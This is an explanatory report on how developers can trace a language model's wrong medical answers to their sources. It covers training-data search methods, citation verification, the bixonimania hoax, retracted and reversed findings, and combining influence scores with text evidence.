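Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes a false answer that Ai2 traced with OLMoTrace. The 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it had no information, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the model's wording, including the false date, in examples from post-training, the fine-tuning stages that follow pretraining. Ai2 then removed text containing knowledge cutoff dates from the post-training data for the 32-billion-parameter version.

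This example comes closest to a complete debugging run with a search tool, although the error was not medical. It lacks the final test of whether removing the text fixed the error. Ai2 doesn't report what the 32B model said about its cutoff, and a correct answer from a larger model would not have isolated the effect of the removal. The error was also easy to trace, because the model used a stock phrase and the post-training data contained only 1.7 million documents.

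Ai2 does not claim that a matching document caused the model's answer. Its announcement says only that the model "may have learned" the date from those examples, and the OLMoTrace paper warns against treating retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as support for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

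An arithmetic problem shows why the caution is justified. Anthropic had studied how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 and traced the answer to calculations inside the model. Ai2 found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in its own training data. A model trained on that data could have memorized the answer or learned to add without needing those examples, so the match doesn't show how the model got its answer.

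Matches can also be useless. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the model wrongly said that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" in documents unrelated to him. The model had probably filled a gap with a typical biography, and no document contained the false claims. Similarly, a search on a medical answer about a rare drug could return many matches for the standard wording and none for the error.

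### Keywords and embeddings

An exact search misses documents that make the same claim in different words. BM25 is less strict because it ignores word order. It gives each document a score:

score = Σ rarity × count × (k + 1) / (count + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum is over the words in the query. "Count" is the number of times the word appears in the document, and "rarity" is roughly the logarithm of the number of documents in the corpus divided by the number that contain the word. The constant k controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much document length matters. With k = 0.9, a word that appears ten times in a document of average length adds only 1.74 times as much to the score as it would if it appeared once, so a page can't reach the top just by repeating "warfarin".

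Embedding search is meant to compare texts by meaning. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. It can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the answer, but the network must first process every document. Storing one vector of 1,024 two-byte numbers for each of Olmo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take about 6.6 TB, and long documents need several vectors.

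On medical text, the older method, BM25, still performs well against embedding models. *When Cases Get Rare*, a 2026 benchmark of clinical search, compared it with 13 of them. BM25 ranked the right passage first 56% of the time, and only one embedding model did better, at 64%. A model trained on PubMed searches scored 21%. Within the first 1,000 results, however, 11 of the 13 embedding models found more of the right passages than BM25. A developer who can review only a few documents might therefore start with BM25 and use embeddings to build a longer list for automatic checks.

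Many systems use both. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 comparison of search methods, merges the two rankings with weights of 0.4 for BM25 and 0.6 for embeddings. The usual formula for this is

combined score = 0.4 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 0.6 / (60 + embedding rank)

which uses only the ranks, because the raw scores are on different scales.

A newer kind of search keeps the word order of an exact match but accepts similar words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens this way, and 95% of queries took less than 0.28 seconds. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also returned "olympics silver medalist". The tool also matched mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers, so a search for a false dose might return the correct one. This makes it harder to count copies of an error, but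 it could help a developer find out whether the corpus also contained the right figure.

### Synonyms, brand names, units and abbreviations

Medical writers use many names for the same thing, so developers need to add those names to the query before they search. Warfarin, for example, also appears under the brand name Coumadin. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) uses a language model to list the brand names of each drug. Its prompt restricts the list to drugs that treat nervous system illnesses, because unrelated drugs can share a brand name.

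For diseases, *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) collects synonyms from Wikipedia pages that redirect to the disease's article, such as "juvenile diabetes" for type 1 diabetes. The word "diabetes" alone doesn't count as a match, since it could mean another type. The method ignores names shorter than four characters to avoid chance matches. In the warfarin case, that rule would exclude "INR" and "AF", a common abbreviation for atrial fibrillation. Developers could keep these abbreviations by counting them only when a second term appears nearby.

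Abbreviations can also have several meanings. "MI" usually stands for myocardial infarction, or heart attack, but it can also mean mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. Embedding models have trouble with abbreviations too. *DR.EHR* (2025) tested how well these models find information in patient records. A general-purpose model scored 87 out of 100 when the record used the same term as the query, 72 when it used a synonym and 57 when it used an abbreviation. A model trained for patient records scored 83 on abbreviations. SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match an abbreviation such as "U.S." to "United States".

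Units cause similar trouble. An exact search for "20 mg" misses "20mg" and "20 milligrams", and a search for "100 mcg" of a thyroid drug misses "0.1 mg", which is the same dose. Embeddings often fail to distinguish such details. The embedding model *InsightEmb* (2026) did poorly at finding medical calculators, where the names of scores, biomarkers and units matter. The remedy was to use BM25 to choose 50 candidates and the embedding model only to rank them.

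### Negation

The sentence "20 mg is not the usual dose of warfarin" contains almost every word of the wrong answer but contradicts it. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how search methods handle such reversals. They used a language model to edit about 63,000 documents so that each contradicted its original claim. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". They then compared the scores of the original and edited versions for the same query.

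When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two embedding models did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from chance. BM25 doesn't account for negation, so the difference in its scores probably came from words that the edit had removed or added. If a document keeps all the words of a false claim and adds "not", BM25 will still rank it high, so a person has to read the document or a program has to check whether it entails the claim.

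Developers may also want documents that contradict the answer, to see whether the model had access to the right information. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, built a search for contradicting documents. It takes the top 1,000 BM25 results, keeps sentences with one of 23 negation patterns such as "no evidence of", and passes them to a model that looks for contradictions. It scored 0.750 on a test set of scientific claims, where always ranking a contradicting document first would score 1. A more complicated method based on embeddings scored 0.023.

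However, the filter can wrongly discard text about doses. A drug label that gives the warfarin dose as 2 to 10 mg contradicts the 20 mg answer without using any negative words, so the filter would discard it.

### What each search finds in the warfarin example

Suppose the model's full answer was "The usual daily maintenance dose of warfarin is 20 mg." The table gives invented wording for the five documents and the likely result of each search. The last column covers a search that requires either name for the drug (warfarin or Coumadin) and either form of the dose ("20 mg" or "20mg"). Infini-gram supports such combinations.

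| Document | Wording | Exact phrases | BM25 | Embeddings | Drug and dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: forum post | "20mg of Coumadin every day is normal" | Missed | Ranked low | Probably found | Found |
| B: warfarin label | "The usual maintenance dose of warfarin is 2 to 10 mg daily" | Partial match | Ranked second | Probably found | Missed |
| C: rivaroxaban text | "The dose of rivaroxaban is 20 mg once daily" | Partial match | Ranked third | Probably found | Missed |
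| D: answer key | "What is the usual daily maintenance dose of warfarin?" "20 mg" | Longest match | Ranked first | Probably found | Found |
| E: copy of A | Same as A | Missed | Ranked low | Probably found | Found |

OLMoTrace would return only document D, because it keeps just one span for an answer this short, and the most distinctive span is "usual daily maintenance dose of warfarin". BM25 would rank the accurate drug label above both false forum posts. Embedding search would probably return all five documents, since they all discuss anticoagulant doses, but their order would be hard to predict.

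The search for drug and dose finds exactly the three documents that contain the error. In a real corpus, it would also return many pages that mention warfarin and 20 mg of something else, such as lists of a patient's medicines, so developers would need to limit the distance between the two terms. The search can't find document C unless developers already suspect a mix-up with rivaroxaban and add that name. Influence scores, by contrast, don't depend on developers guessing the right words.

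### Who can search the training data

Any developer that has kept its training data can build such an index. Google, for example, could search its CT reports for "basilar ganglia".

Outsiders can search a model's training corpus only if it is public. Ai2 publishes the data for all training stages of its Olmo models, and Willison mentions other fully open projects, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. Most leading developers don't publish their corpora, even when they release a model's weights. Researchers can search a different, public corpus instead, as Ravichander and colleagues did for Llama and GPT models, but finding no match there is weak evidence about what the model was trained on. Even the Olmo 3 corpus probably lacks many medical journal articles, because Ai2 doesn't collect text from sites that forbid it, including paywalled content.

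Disclosure rules don't close this gap. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, companies name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content, but can describe private datasets in general terms. An outsider might learn from a summary that a developer scraped a particular health forum, but not whether the data included a certain post. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on a modest amount of medical data generally doesn't have to publish a summary at all, so a faulty answer key like document D could stay hidden.

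In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends that manufacturers tell the agency where their training data came from, how large the dataset is and which patients it represents. It also suggests giving users a short summary of the model. The summary could show that the training data included few children, for example, but it wouldn't let an outsider search the data for a particular sentence. Such guidance is not binding, and the device rules usually don't cover general chatbots whose makers don't market them for medical use.

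### Models trained on patient records

Some medical models learn from patient records, which developers can't freely publish or hand to reviewers. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this kind of text the models can reproduce. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checked whether the model's continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original.

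| Model | Training text | Reproduced | Llama 2 for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Clinical guidelines | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Meditron-70B | Clinical guidelines | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Meditron-7B | PubMed abstracts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Me-LLaMA-13B | Hospital notes | 15.3% | 0.1% |

The differences between types of text suggest that exact search is more likely to find the source of an answer based on a guideline or a hospital note than one based on a research abstract. But much of the memorized text had no medical use. In a sample of 800 longer matches from Meditron-7B, 192 were copies of the same website disclaimer, and 118 contained drug information.

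Fine-tuning didn't remove much of this material. Meditron-7B reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from 8.9% of the guidelines before fine-tuning and 7.9% after. Developers who trace an error in a fine-tuned model therefore still need to search the earlier training data.

The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. After fine-tuning, the model's first suggested diagnosis was right in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. But when the researchers prompted the model with its training records, its outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. They had deliberately left the records identifiable, so the figure shows what could leak without any protection. An outsider without the records would probably extract less.

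A search tool can expose the same information more directly. OLMoTrace displays 80 tokens around each match and up to 500 on request, which in a hospital note could include the patient's name, diagnosis and family history. Even showing only the number of matches can reveal something about a person, for example when a search for their name together with a diagnosis returns one result.

US privacy law generally prevents a hospital from giving identifiable records to outside reviewers without the patient's permission or a special legal arrangement. The usual solution is to remove identifying details first, but software that does this makes mistakes. In 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records, reviewers on the Yale project found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details, such as a history of substance use or a death in the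 family, that fall outside the standard definition of protected information.

Removing more information makes the documents safer to share but harder to judge. A reviewer may need the date of a note to decide whether a treatment was appropriate at the time, but de-identification normally removes exact dates. For records like these, it may be more practical for the matches to be reviewed inside the hospital's own systems by clinicians who already have permission to see them.

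## Checking and following the citations behind a wrong answer

When a wrong answer comes with citations, developers can read the cited documents before searching a whole corpus. But a citation is not a record of where the answer came from, and what developers can learn from it depends on how the system produced the citation.

### How a citation gets into an answer

Some systems retrieve documents first and have the model cite them as it writes. When the answer is wrong, the cited text may or may not be the cause. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) warn that models can pass retrieval tests while mixing in what they learned in training. Developers can check whether the error came from the cited text by editing that text and asking the question again. Suppose a model cites a web page for its 20 mg dose of warfarin. If the developers change the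 figure on the page to 15 mg and the model then answers 15 mg, it is taking the dose from the page. If it still answers 20 mg, the dose probably comes from its training.

Without retrieval, a model has to produce references from memory, and it can combine a real author with a paper that doesn't exist. Even a correct reference shows only that the model learned the reference. Other papers may have cited a famous trial thousands of times, and the model could have learned its title from them without training on the trial itself. Developers should save the original answer, because asking again may produce different references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations*, a study of model-generated references in neurocritical care, notes that for this reason nobody can reproduce its exact set.

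Other systems write the answer first and then look for documents that match each statement. A document found this way can't have affected the answer unless it was also in the training data or the prompt. The search may find a page with the same mistake, or it may find an accurate paper on the same subject, and citing that paper makes the wrong answer look verified.

A product can use more than one of these methods in the same answer, so its logs need to record how and when the system obtained each citation.

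### Checking whether a source supports a claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A working link doesn't prove that the cited source exists, because the link may open a different one. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (scar tissue that bends the penis), two reviewers allowed for links that opened a different source that did contain the information.

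To check whether a cited source supports an answer, developers first split the answer into single claims. Suppose the model wrote "The usual daily dose of warfarin is 20 mg, adjusted to the INR" and cited the drug label. The label supports the adjustment but contradicts the dose. Someone who judged the whole sentence might record partial support and miss the dangerous dose. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits long medical answers this way so that developers can trace and correct each fact separately.

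The next step is to fetch the source and decide whether it entails the claim. A clinician or a language model can act as the judge. The judge should rely only on the source, because one that uses its own medical knowledge may approve a true statement that the source doesn't contain. If the full paper is behind a paywall, the judge may see only the abstract.

A claim that passes this check can still be false, like the 20 mg dose in the forum post.

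### How often medical citations hold up

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated these steps in a program called SourceCheckup, which they describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of responses contained at least one statement that the sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its responses contained at least one such statement.

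Those two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain responses. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

The program used a language model as its judge. In the project's preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of judgments about whether a source supported a statement. That is good enough to compare models, but a developer investigating one harmful answer should have a clinician read the source, because GPT-4 differed from the doctors on roughly one judgment in eight.

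Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, compared references recalled from memory with references added afterward. They used two measures:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations taken together / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement at least partly / all citations

Suppose an answer makes two statements about warfarin, with two citations each. The first statement gives a dose of 20 mg, which neither of its citations supports. The second says that doctors adjust the dose to the INR. One of its citations fully supports this, and the other is irrelevant. Recall is 1/2 because one of the two statements is supported, and precision is 1/4 because one of the four citations supports its statement.

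The team asked the models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and had them explain their answers. When the models had to cite from memory, two smaller ones gave references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its references well, but all of them dated from before 2018. The team couldn't score these references automatically because it had no reliable access to their text.

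For the other method, a search program attached PubMed documents, typically three, to each statement after the model had answered:

| Model | Correct yes/no answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0% | 60.9% | 53.9% |
| UltraMedical | 68.1% | 52.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 79.7% | 81.0% |

GPT-4o got about 12% of the questions wrong, and the search program attached papers to those answers too. Wang and colleagues' own method retrieves documents before the model answers and searches again afterward. They report that it improves recall by up to 47% and precision by up to 32% over earlier methods.

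A more demanding approach is to have the model quote the exact words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this on 14 models with 222 synthetic questions about four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All the models received the same retrieved sections for each question. A program checked whether each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model then judged whether the quotes supported every part of the claim. The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all their claims:

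| Model | Has a verbatim quote | Quote fully supports the claim | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

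In most failures, the claim included a detail that was missing from the quote. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, but the quote gave the dose and not the 12 weeks. Less often, a model turned a weak recommendation into a strong one or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone. Of the roughly 7,000 claims with a verbatim quote, the judge found only two that the quote contradicted.

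For claims with missing details, Zhang and colleagues searched the rest of the text the model had received. They found much of the evidence there, but the models had quoted too little of it. The last column of the table includes the claims recovered this way. An incomplete quote is therefore weak evidence that a model took a claim from its training data. Claims that still have no support after the wider search are better candidates for tracing.

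Two of the paper's authors labeled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their agreement with each other. The guidelines contained the answers to the test questions, and models would probably do worse on questions the guidelines don't cover.

### Training models to remember their sources

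In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to cite the documents its facts came from. They gave each training document an identifier and trained the model to associate that identifier with the document's contents. Then they fine-tuned the model to give a supporting document's identifier with its answer. On synthetic data, the model learned to cite its training documents without becoming much worse at predicting text. Training on altered versions of each document was important to this result.

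*CitePretrain* (Huang et al., 2025) extended the idea to real web pages, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Its method, active indexing, adds synthetic text that restates each fact in several ways, and trains the model to produce facts from a document's identifier and the identifier from a fact. In tests on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, this raised citation precision by up to 30.2% compared with only adding an identifier to each document. Results were still improving when the synthetic text reached 16 times the length of the original. Adding that much text would take a great deal of compute for a pretraining corpus but would be manageable for a few thousand medical questions and answers.

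Developers have to add these identifiers during training, so the method can't help with a finished model. The model also predicts the identifier, so in the warfarin example it could cite the faulty answer key even if it would have given the same dose when trained on the forum posts but not the answer key. Developers would still need influence scores or counterfactual retraining to show that the cited document contributed to the answer.

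### Following a false claim: bixonimania

Developers may have to follow a chain of several citations to find where a claim began. Bixonimania is an unusually clear example because its inventor has explained how she created it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up this eye condition to see whether language models would repeat it. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, under the headline *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

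The order of events matters for tracing the claim. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, gives the date of the Copilot answer. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* gives the date of the first preprint (a paper posted without peer review).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A blog post on Medium introduces bixonimania |
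| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes it as a real, fairly rare condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes an article that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the hoax |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

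The *Cureus* article was *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. It called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was "underway". Someone who traced a chatbot's answer to this article would find a study of real patients in a peer-reviewed journal, but none of those patients had a diagnosis of bixonimania. Banchhor and colleagues had sorted all 250 into four other types, so the only support for the sentence about bixonimania was the citation attached to it.

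That citation leads to *Bixonimania* (2024), by the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. The preprint exists and describes a new condition linked to blue light, so an entailment check would pass most of the sentence. A strict check would flag the rest, because the preprint called for further research but did not report that any was underway.

A person who read the full text would have rejected the source. *Bixonimania* describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. The abstract includes neither clue, but it mentions skin types "Q and Z", although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI, and gives blue light a wavelength of 500–700 nanometers, which covers green to red. A program that checked only the abstract would probably have accepted the source despite these errors.

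Two of the preprint's references are dated 2023 and have "bixonimania" in their titles, but Osmanovic Thunström invented the disease in 2024, and following the citations leads to no patients.

### Had the chatbots learned the claim or found it online?

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all treated bixonimania as real in April 2024. Users got some of these answers by asking about bixonimania by name, and others by asking about discolored eyelids and blue light.

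Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment expecting the fake pages to enter training data through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use for training. She explains this in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, where she also mentions that chatbots now take information from the internet in real time.

Copilot more likely got its answer from live search than from its training data. It described the disease 13 days before the first preprint appeared, so neither preprint could have been its source. The first blog post was only four weeks old. For the answer to have come from training on that post, a crawler would have had to collect it and Microsoft would have had to release a model trained on it within those four weeks. Copilot was connected to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which could have found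 the post much sooner.

Copilot may also have accepted the question's assumption that the disease was real. Its answer began "Bixonimania is indeed", which suggests that the user had asked about the disease by name. Mo and colleagues' tests with invented drugs showed how readily models accept a plausible medical name. Unless the user had mentioned blue light, Gemini's answer that it caused the condition is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the name suggests blue light.

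Knowing which product gave an answer doesn't establish whether it searched the web, because a chatbot with web access may not use it for every question. A Reuters Institute report on chatbots and news lists Google Bard (now Gemini) and the business version of ChatGPT among those that could fetch web pages around that time. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They* reports that ChatGPT answered correctly about a US attack on Caracas two days after it happened, long after the model's training data ended. When *Wired* asked the same question, ChatGPT denied that the attack had happened.

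Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

| Evidence | Learned in training | Found by live search | Guessed from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search log | No relevant page | Contains a page about bixonimania | No relevant page |
| Same model with search turned off | Still describes the disease | No longer describes it | Still describes it |
| Training data that ended before March 2024 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
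| Another invented name that nobody has published | Rejected, if the model can spot unknown names | Rejected, if the search finds nothing | Accepted as real |
| Symptoms only, with search turned off | May name bixonimania | Doesn't name it | Doesn't name it |

The symptom test is especially informative because no model would arrive at the word "bixonimania" by chance. In Osmanovic Thunström's conversations of this kind, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. If she had turned search off, this would be strong evidence that the model learned the word in training, but she doesn't mention doing so in her account. Distinctive errors could help too. A model that gave the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometers would probably have taken it from the preprint or a copy.

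A ChatGPT answer from 2026 shows what it might look like when a model has not learned a claim. In Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, a columnist describes asking ChatGPT about bixonimania roughly a month after the *Nature* report. ChatGPT didn't recognize the term and suggested it was a typo. A web search would have found plenty of coverage of the hoax by then, so the model most likely answered from memory and had not learned the claim. We can't tell from this answer what the 2024 version had learned.

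Nobody appears to have published search logs for the original answers or tested the same questions with search turned off. Copilot's answer most likely came from a live search or from the question itself, and the source of the other answers is still unknown. The source affects the fix, because a developer can block a page from search results in minutes, but that won't remove a claim stored in the model's parameters.

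### Citations to claims that no longer stand

Hindustan Times reports that *Cureus* retracted its article only after *Nature* contacted the journal. The article had been online for 16 months by then. A corpus collected during that period could contain it with no sign of a problem. Even a later corpus may not connect the article to its retraction, because journals often publish the notice as a separate document.

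Developers can look for retractions by comparing the identifiers of cited papers with a database of retracted papers, such as Retraction Watch's. *Weekend reads* (2025), published by Retraction Watch, reports that this database contains more than 60,000 retractions. It is now part of Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers. Developers should repeat the check regularly, since a paper may be retracted after they last checked it.

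A clean result is only weak evidence that a paper is sound, because someone has to notice a problem before a journal can retract it. In August 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about a case report in the journal *Medicine* on a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics suspected that the report's images came from a 2015 satirical paper. A week later, the journal retracted the report and five others that shared authors with it.

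A medical claim can also stop being valid without misconduct or retraction. In a medical reversal, better evidence shows that an established treatment doesn't work or does harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to some patients after heart attacks to suppress extra heartbeats associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

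The earlier papers remain accurate about the extra heartbeats, so journals had no reason to retract them. A model could cite one correctly, pass an entailment check and still recommend a dangerous treatment. Such cases are not rare, as Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) found 396 medical reversals among roughly 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exact quotation doesn't solve this problem either, because a model can quote an outdated source perfectly. To find a reversal, developers have to look for newer trials and compare the claim with the current guideline. This check is most important for references a model recalls from memory. In the MedCite test, for example, GPT-4o's references all predated 2018, so they couldn't include the trials that have overturned treatments since then.

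## Combining influence scores with evidence of what documents say

Developers can combine influence scores with text searches to look for documents that state the wrong claim and seem to have led the model to learn it. Influence scores alone can pick out documents unrelated to the error, and text searches alone can pick out documents that had no effect on the model. Worledge and colleagues, at Stanford, define both kinds of evidence in the same terms, which makes it easier to see how they relate.

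### The Stanford framework

The framework begins with the attributable unit, the part of an answer that needs a source. A unit consists of the question, the answer, and the positions of the first and last tokens of that part. Suppose a model writes "The usual daily dose of warfarin is 20 mg, adjusted to the INR." Developers would treat the dose and the adjustment as separate units, because only the dose is wrong.

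The source domain is the collection of documents to search, such as a fine-tuning set or the web. An evaluator is a procedure that takes a unit and a document and returns a score, v. It can be a program or a person's judgment. Developers choose a cutoff, α, and keep the pairs that reach it:

attribution set = all pairs (unit, document) with v(unit, document) ≥ α

An optional relevance function ranks the documents that pass. It could rank drug labels above forum posts when choosing citations for a reader. A developer looking for the origin of an error might prefer the opposite order.

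Corroborative evaluators return 1 if the document supports the unit and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest is exact match, which requires the unit's words to appear in the document. A paraphrase evaluator also accepts a statement with the same meaning in different words. An entailment evaluator accepts any document from which the unit follows. For example, if the unit is "The usual warfarin dose is 20 mg a day", a document that says "The usual warfarin dose is 10 mg every morning and 10 mg every evening" would fail exact match but pass the entailment test, because the two doses add up to 20 mg a day.

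Contributive evaluators return a score between 0 and 1 for how much a training document mattered to the model. One version measures the change in loss on the answer, the kind of change that influence scores estimate. The other uses the model's answer after retraining without the document. It returns 1 if the new answer no longer supports the original claim, and 0 if it does.

Suppose developers retrain the warfarin model without document D, the faulty answer key, and it now answers "20 milligrams". The loss on "20 mg" may have changed a lot, but the answer means the same thing, so an evaluator based on entailment returns 0. The evaluator returns 1 if the model answers "5 mg", but also if it answers "30 mg", so developers still have to check that the new answer is right.

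The two versions can disagree about a whole set of documents. In the warfarin example with 1,000 training documents, A, C, D and E each have a small effect on the loss, but the model would still answer 20 mg if all four were removed, so an evaluator based on meaning would return no documents. Worledge and colleagues recommend research on such evaluators and knew of no one who had tried them on large language models. For errors that many documents support, developers would have to apply these evaluators to groups of documents.

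### Why debugging needs both kinds of evidence

Worledge and colleagues list debugging among the uses that need both influence scores and evidence of what documents say, since developers can't rely on either alone to choose which documents to correct.

They also note that debugging requires finding all the sources of an error. A reader who wants to verify a dose needs only one good reference, but a developer who misses three copies of a false post may retrain the model and get the same wrong answer. Requiring both kinds of evidence shortens the list of suspected sources but makes such misses more likely.

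Their proposal for applying this idea to medical question answering is only a few sentences long, and has medical experts help inspect the flagged sources. For models that summarize clinical notes, they also suggest checking whether the influential training documents are medically relevant, and monitoring the model more closely if they aren't. They leave building a combined system to future work.

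### Four kinds of document

The table sorts the warfarin documents by both kinds of evidence, with their influence scores in brackets. F is a new invented document, a scanned patient leaflet that gives 20 mg as the usual daily dose of warfarin but has an influence score of zero.

| | States the error | Doesn't state the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the model toward the error | D (3.0), A (2.0), E (2.0) | C (1.5) |
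| Doesn't push the model toward the error | F (0) | B (−1.5) |

Documents A, D and E are the best candidates for correction or removal. A clinician can quickly confirm that the dose is wrong, and the scores give developers reason to expect that fixing the documents will affect the answer.

Document C, the text about rivaroxaban, is accurate and should stay. Its score suggests that the model confuses the two drugs, so adding text that contrasts their doses may help more than deleting anything. But irrelevant documents with large gradients also end up in this cell, so a reviewer has to decide whether each document has a plausible connection to the error, such as a related drug or the same number.

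Removing F probably won't fix the current model, but developers should still correct F because the next model they train on the corpus may learn from it. F's score of zero may also be misleading, since memorization and duplicate copies can lower a document's score. If F repeats a claim found in many other documents, developers should score all of these documents as a group before ruling F out.

B is the correct drug label, and its negative score means training on it pushes the model toward the right dose. Deleting it would make the error slightly worse, while giving it more weight in training might help. Almost everything else in the corpus belongs in the same cell as B, with a score close to zero.

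The cutoff affects the sorting too. If developers kept only scores of 2.5 or more, A and E would move into the same cell as F, and the false forum post would look harmless.

### Ways to combine the evidence

The approach that takes the least computation is to search the corpus for related text and compute influence scores only for the documents found. *LoRIF*, a paper on storing gradients compactly, reports that computing and storing gradients for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples took about 68 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a billion documents of similar length would take about three and a half years, while 30,000 would take less than an hour. Worledge and colleagues expected this kind of filtering to become normal as models and datasets grew.

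A text filter also makes the next step harder, because the remaining documents all resemble the question. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding one distractor for every document that taught the model an invented fact. The distractors had the same format as the test questions but were about something else. TRAK then recovered almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC recovered fewer than before. BM25 still did well because each fact involved a unique made-up name. With log-odds gradients and only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document, EK-FAC recovered nearly all the right documents despite the distractors. Developers who filter by text first therefore have a particular reason to make those two changes to EK-FAC.

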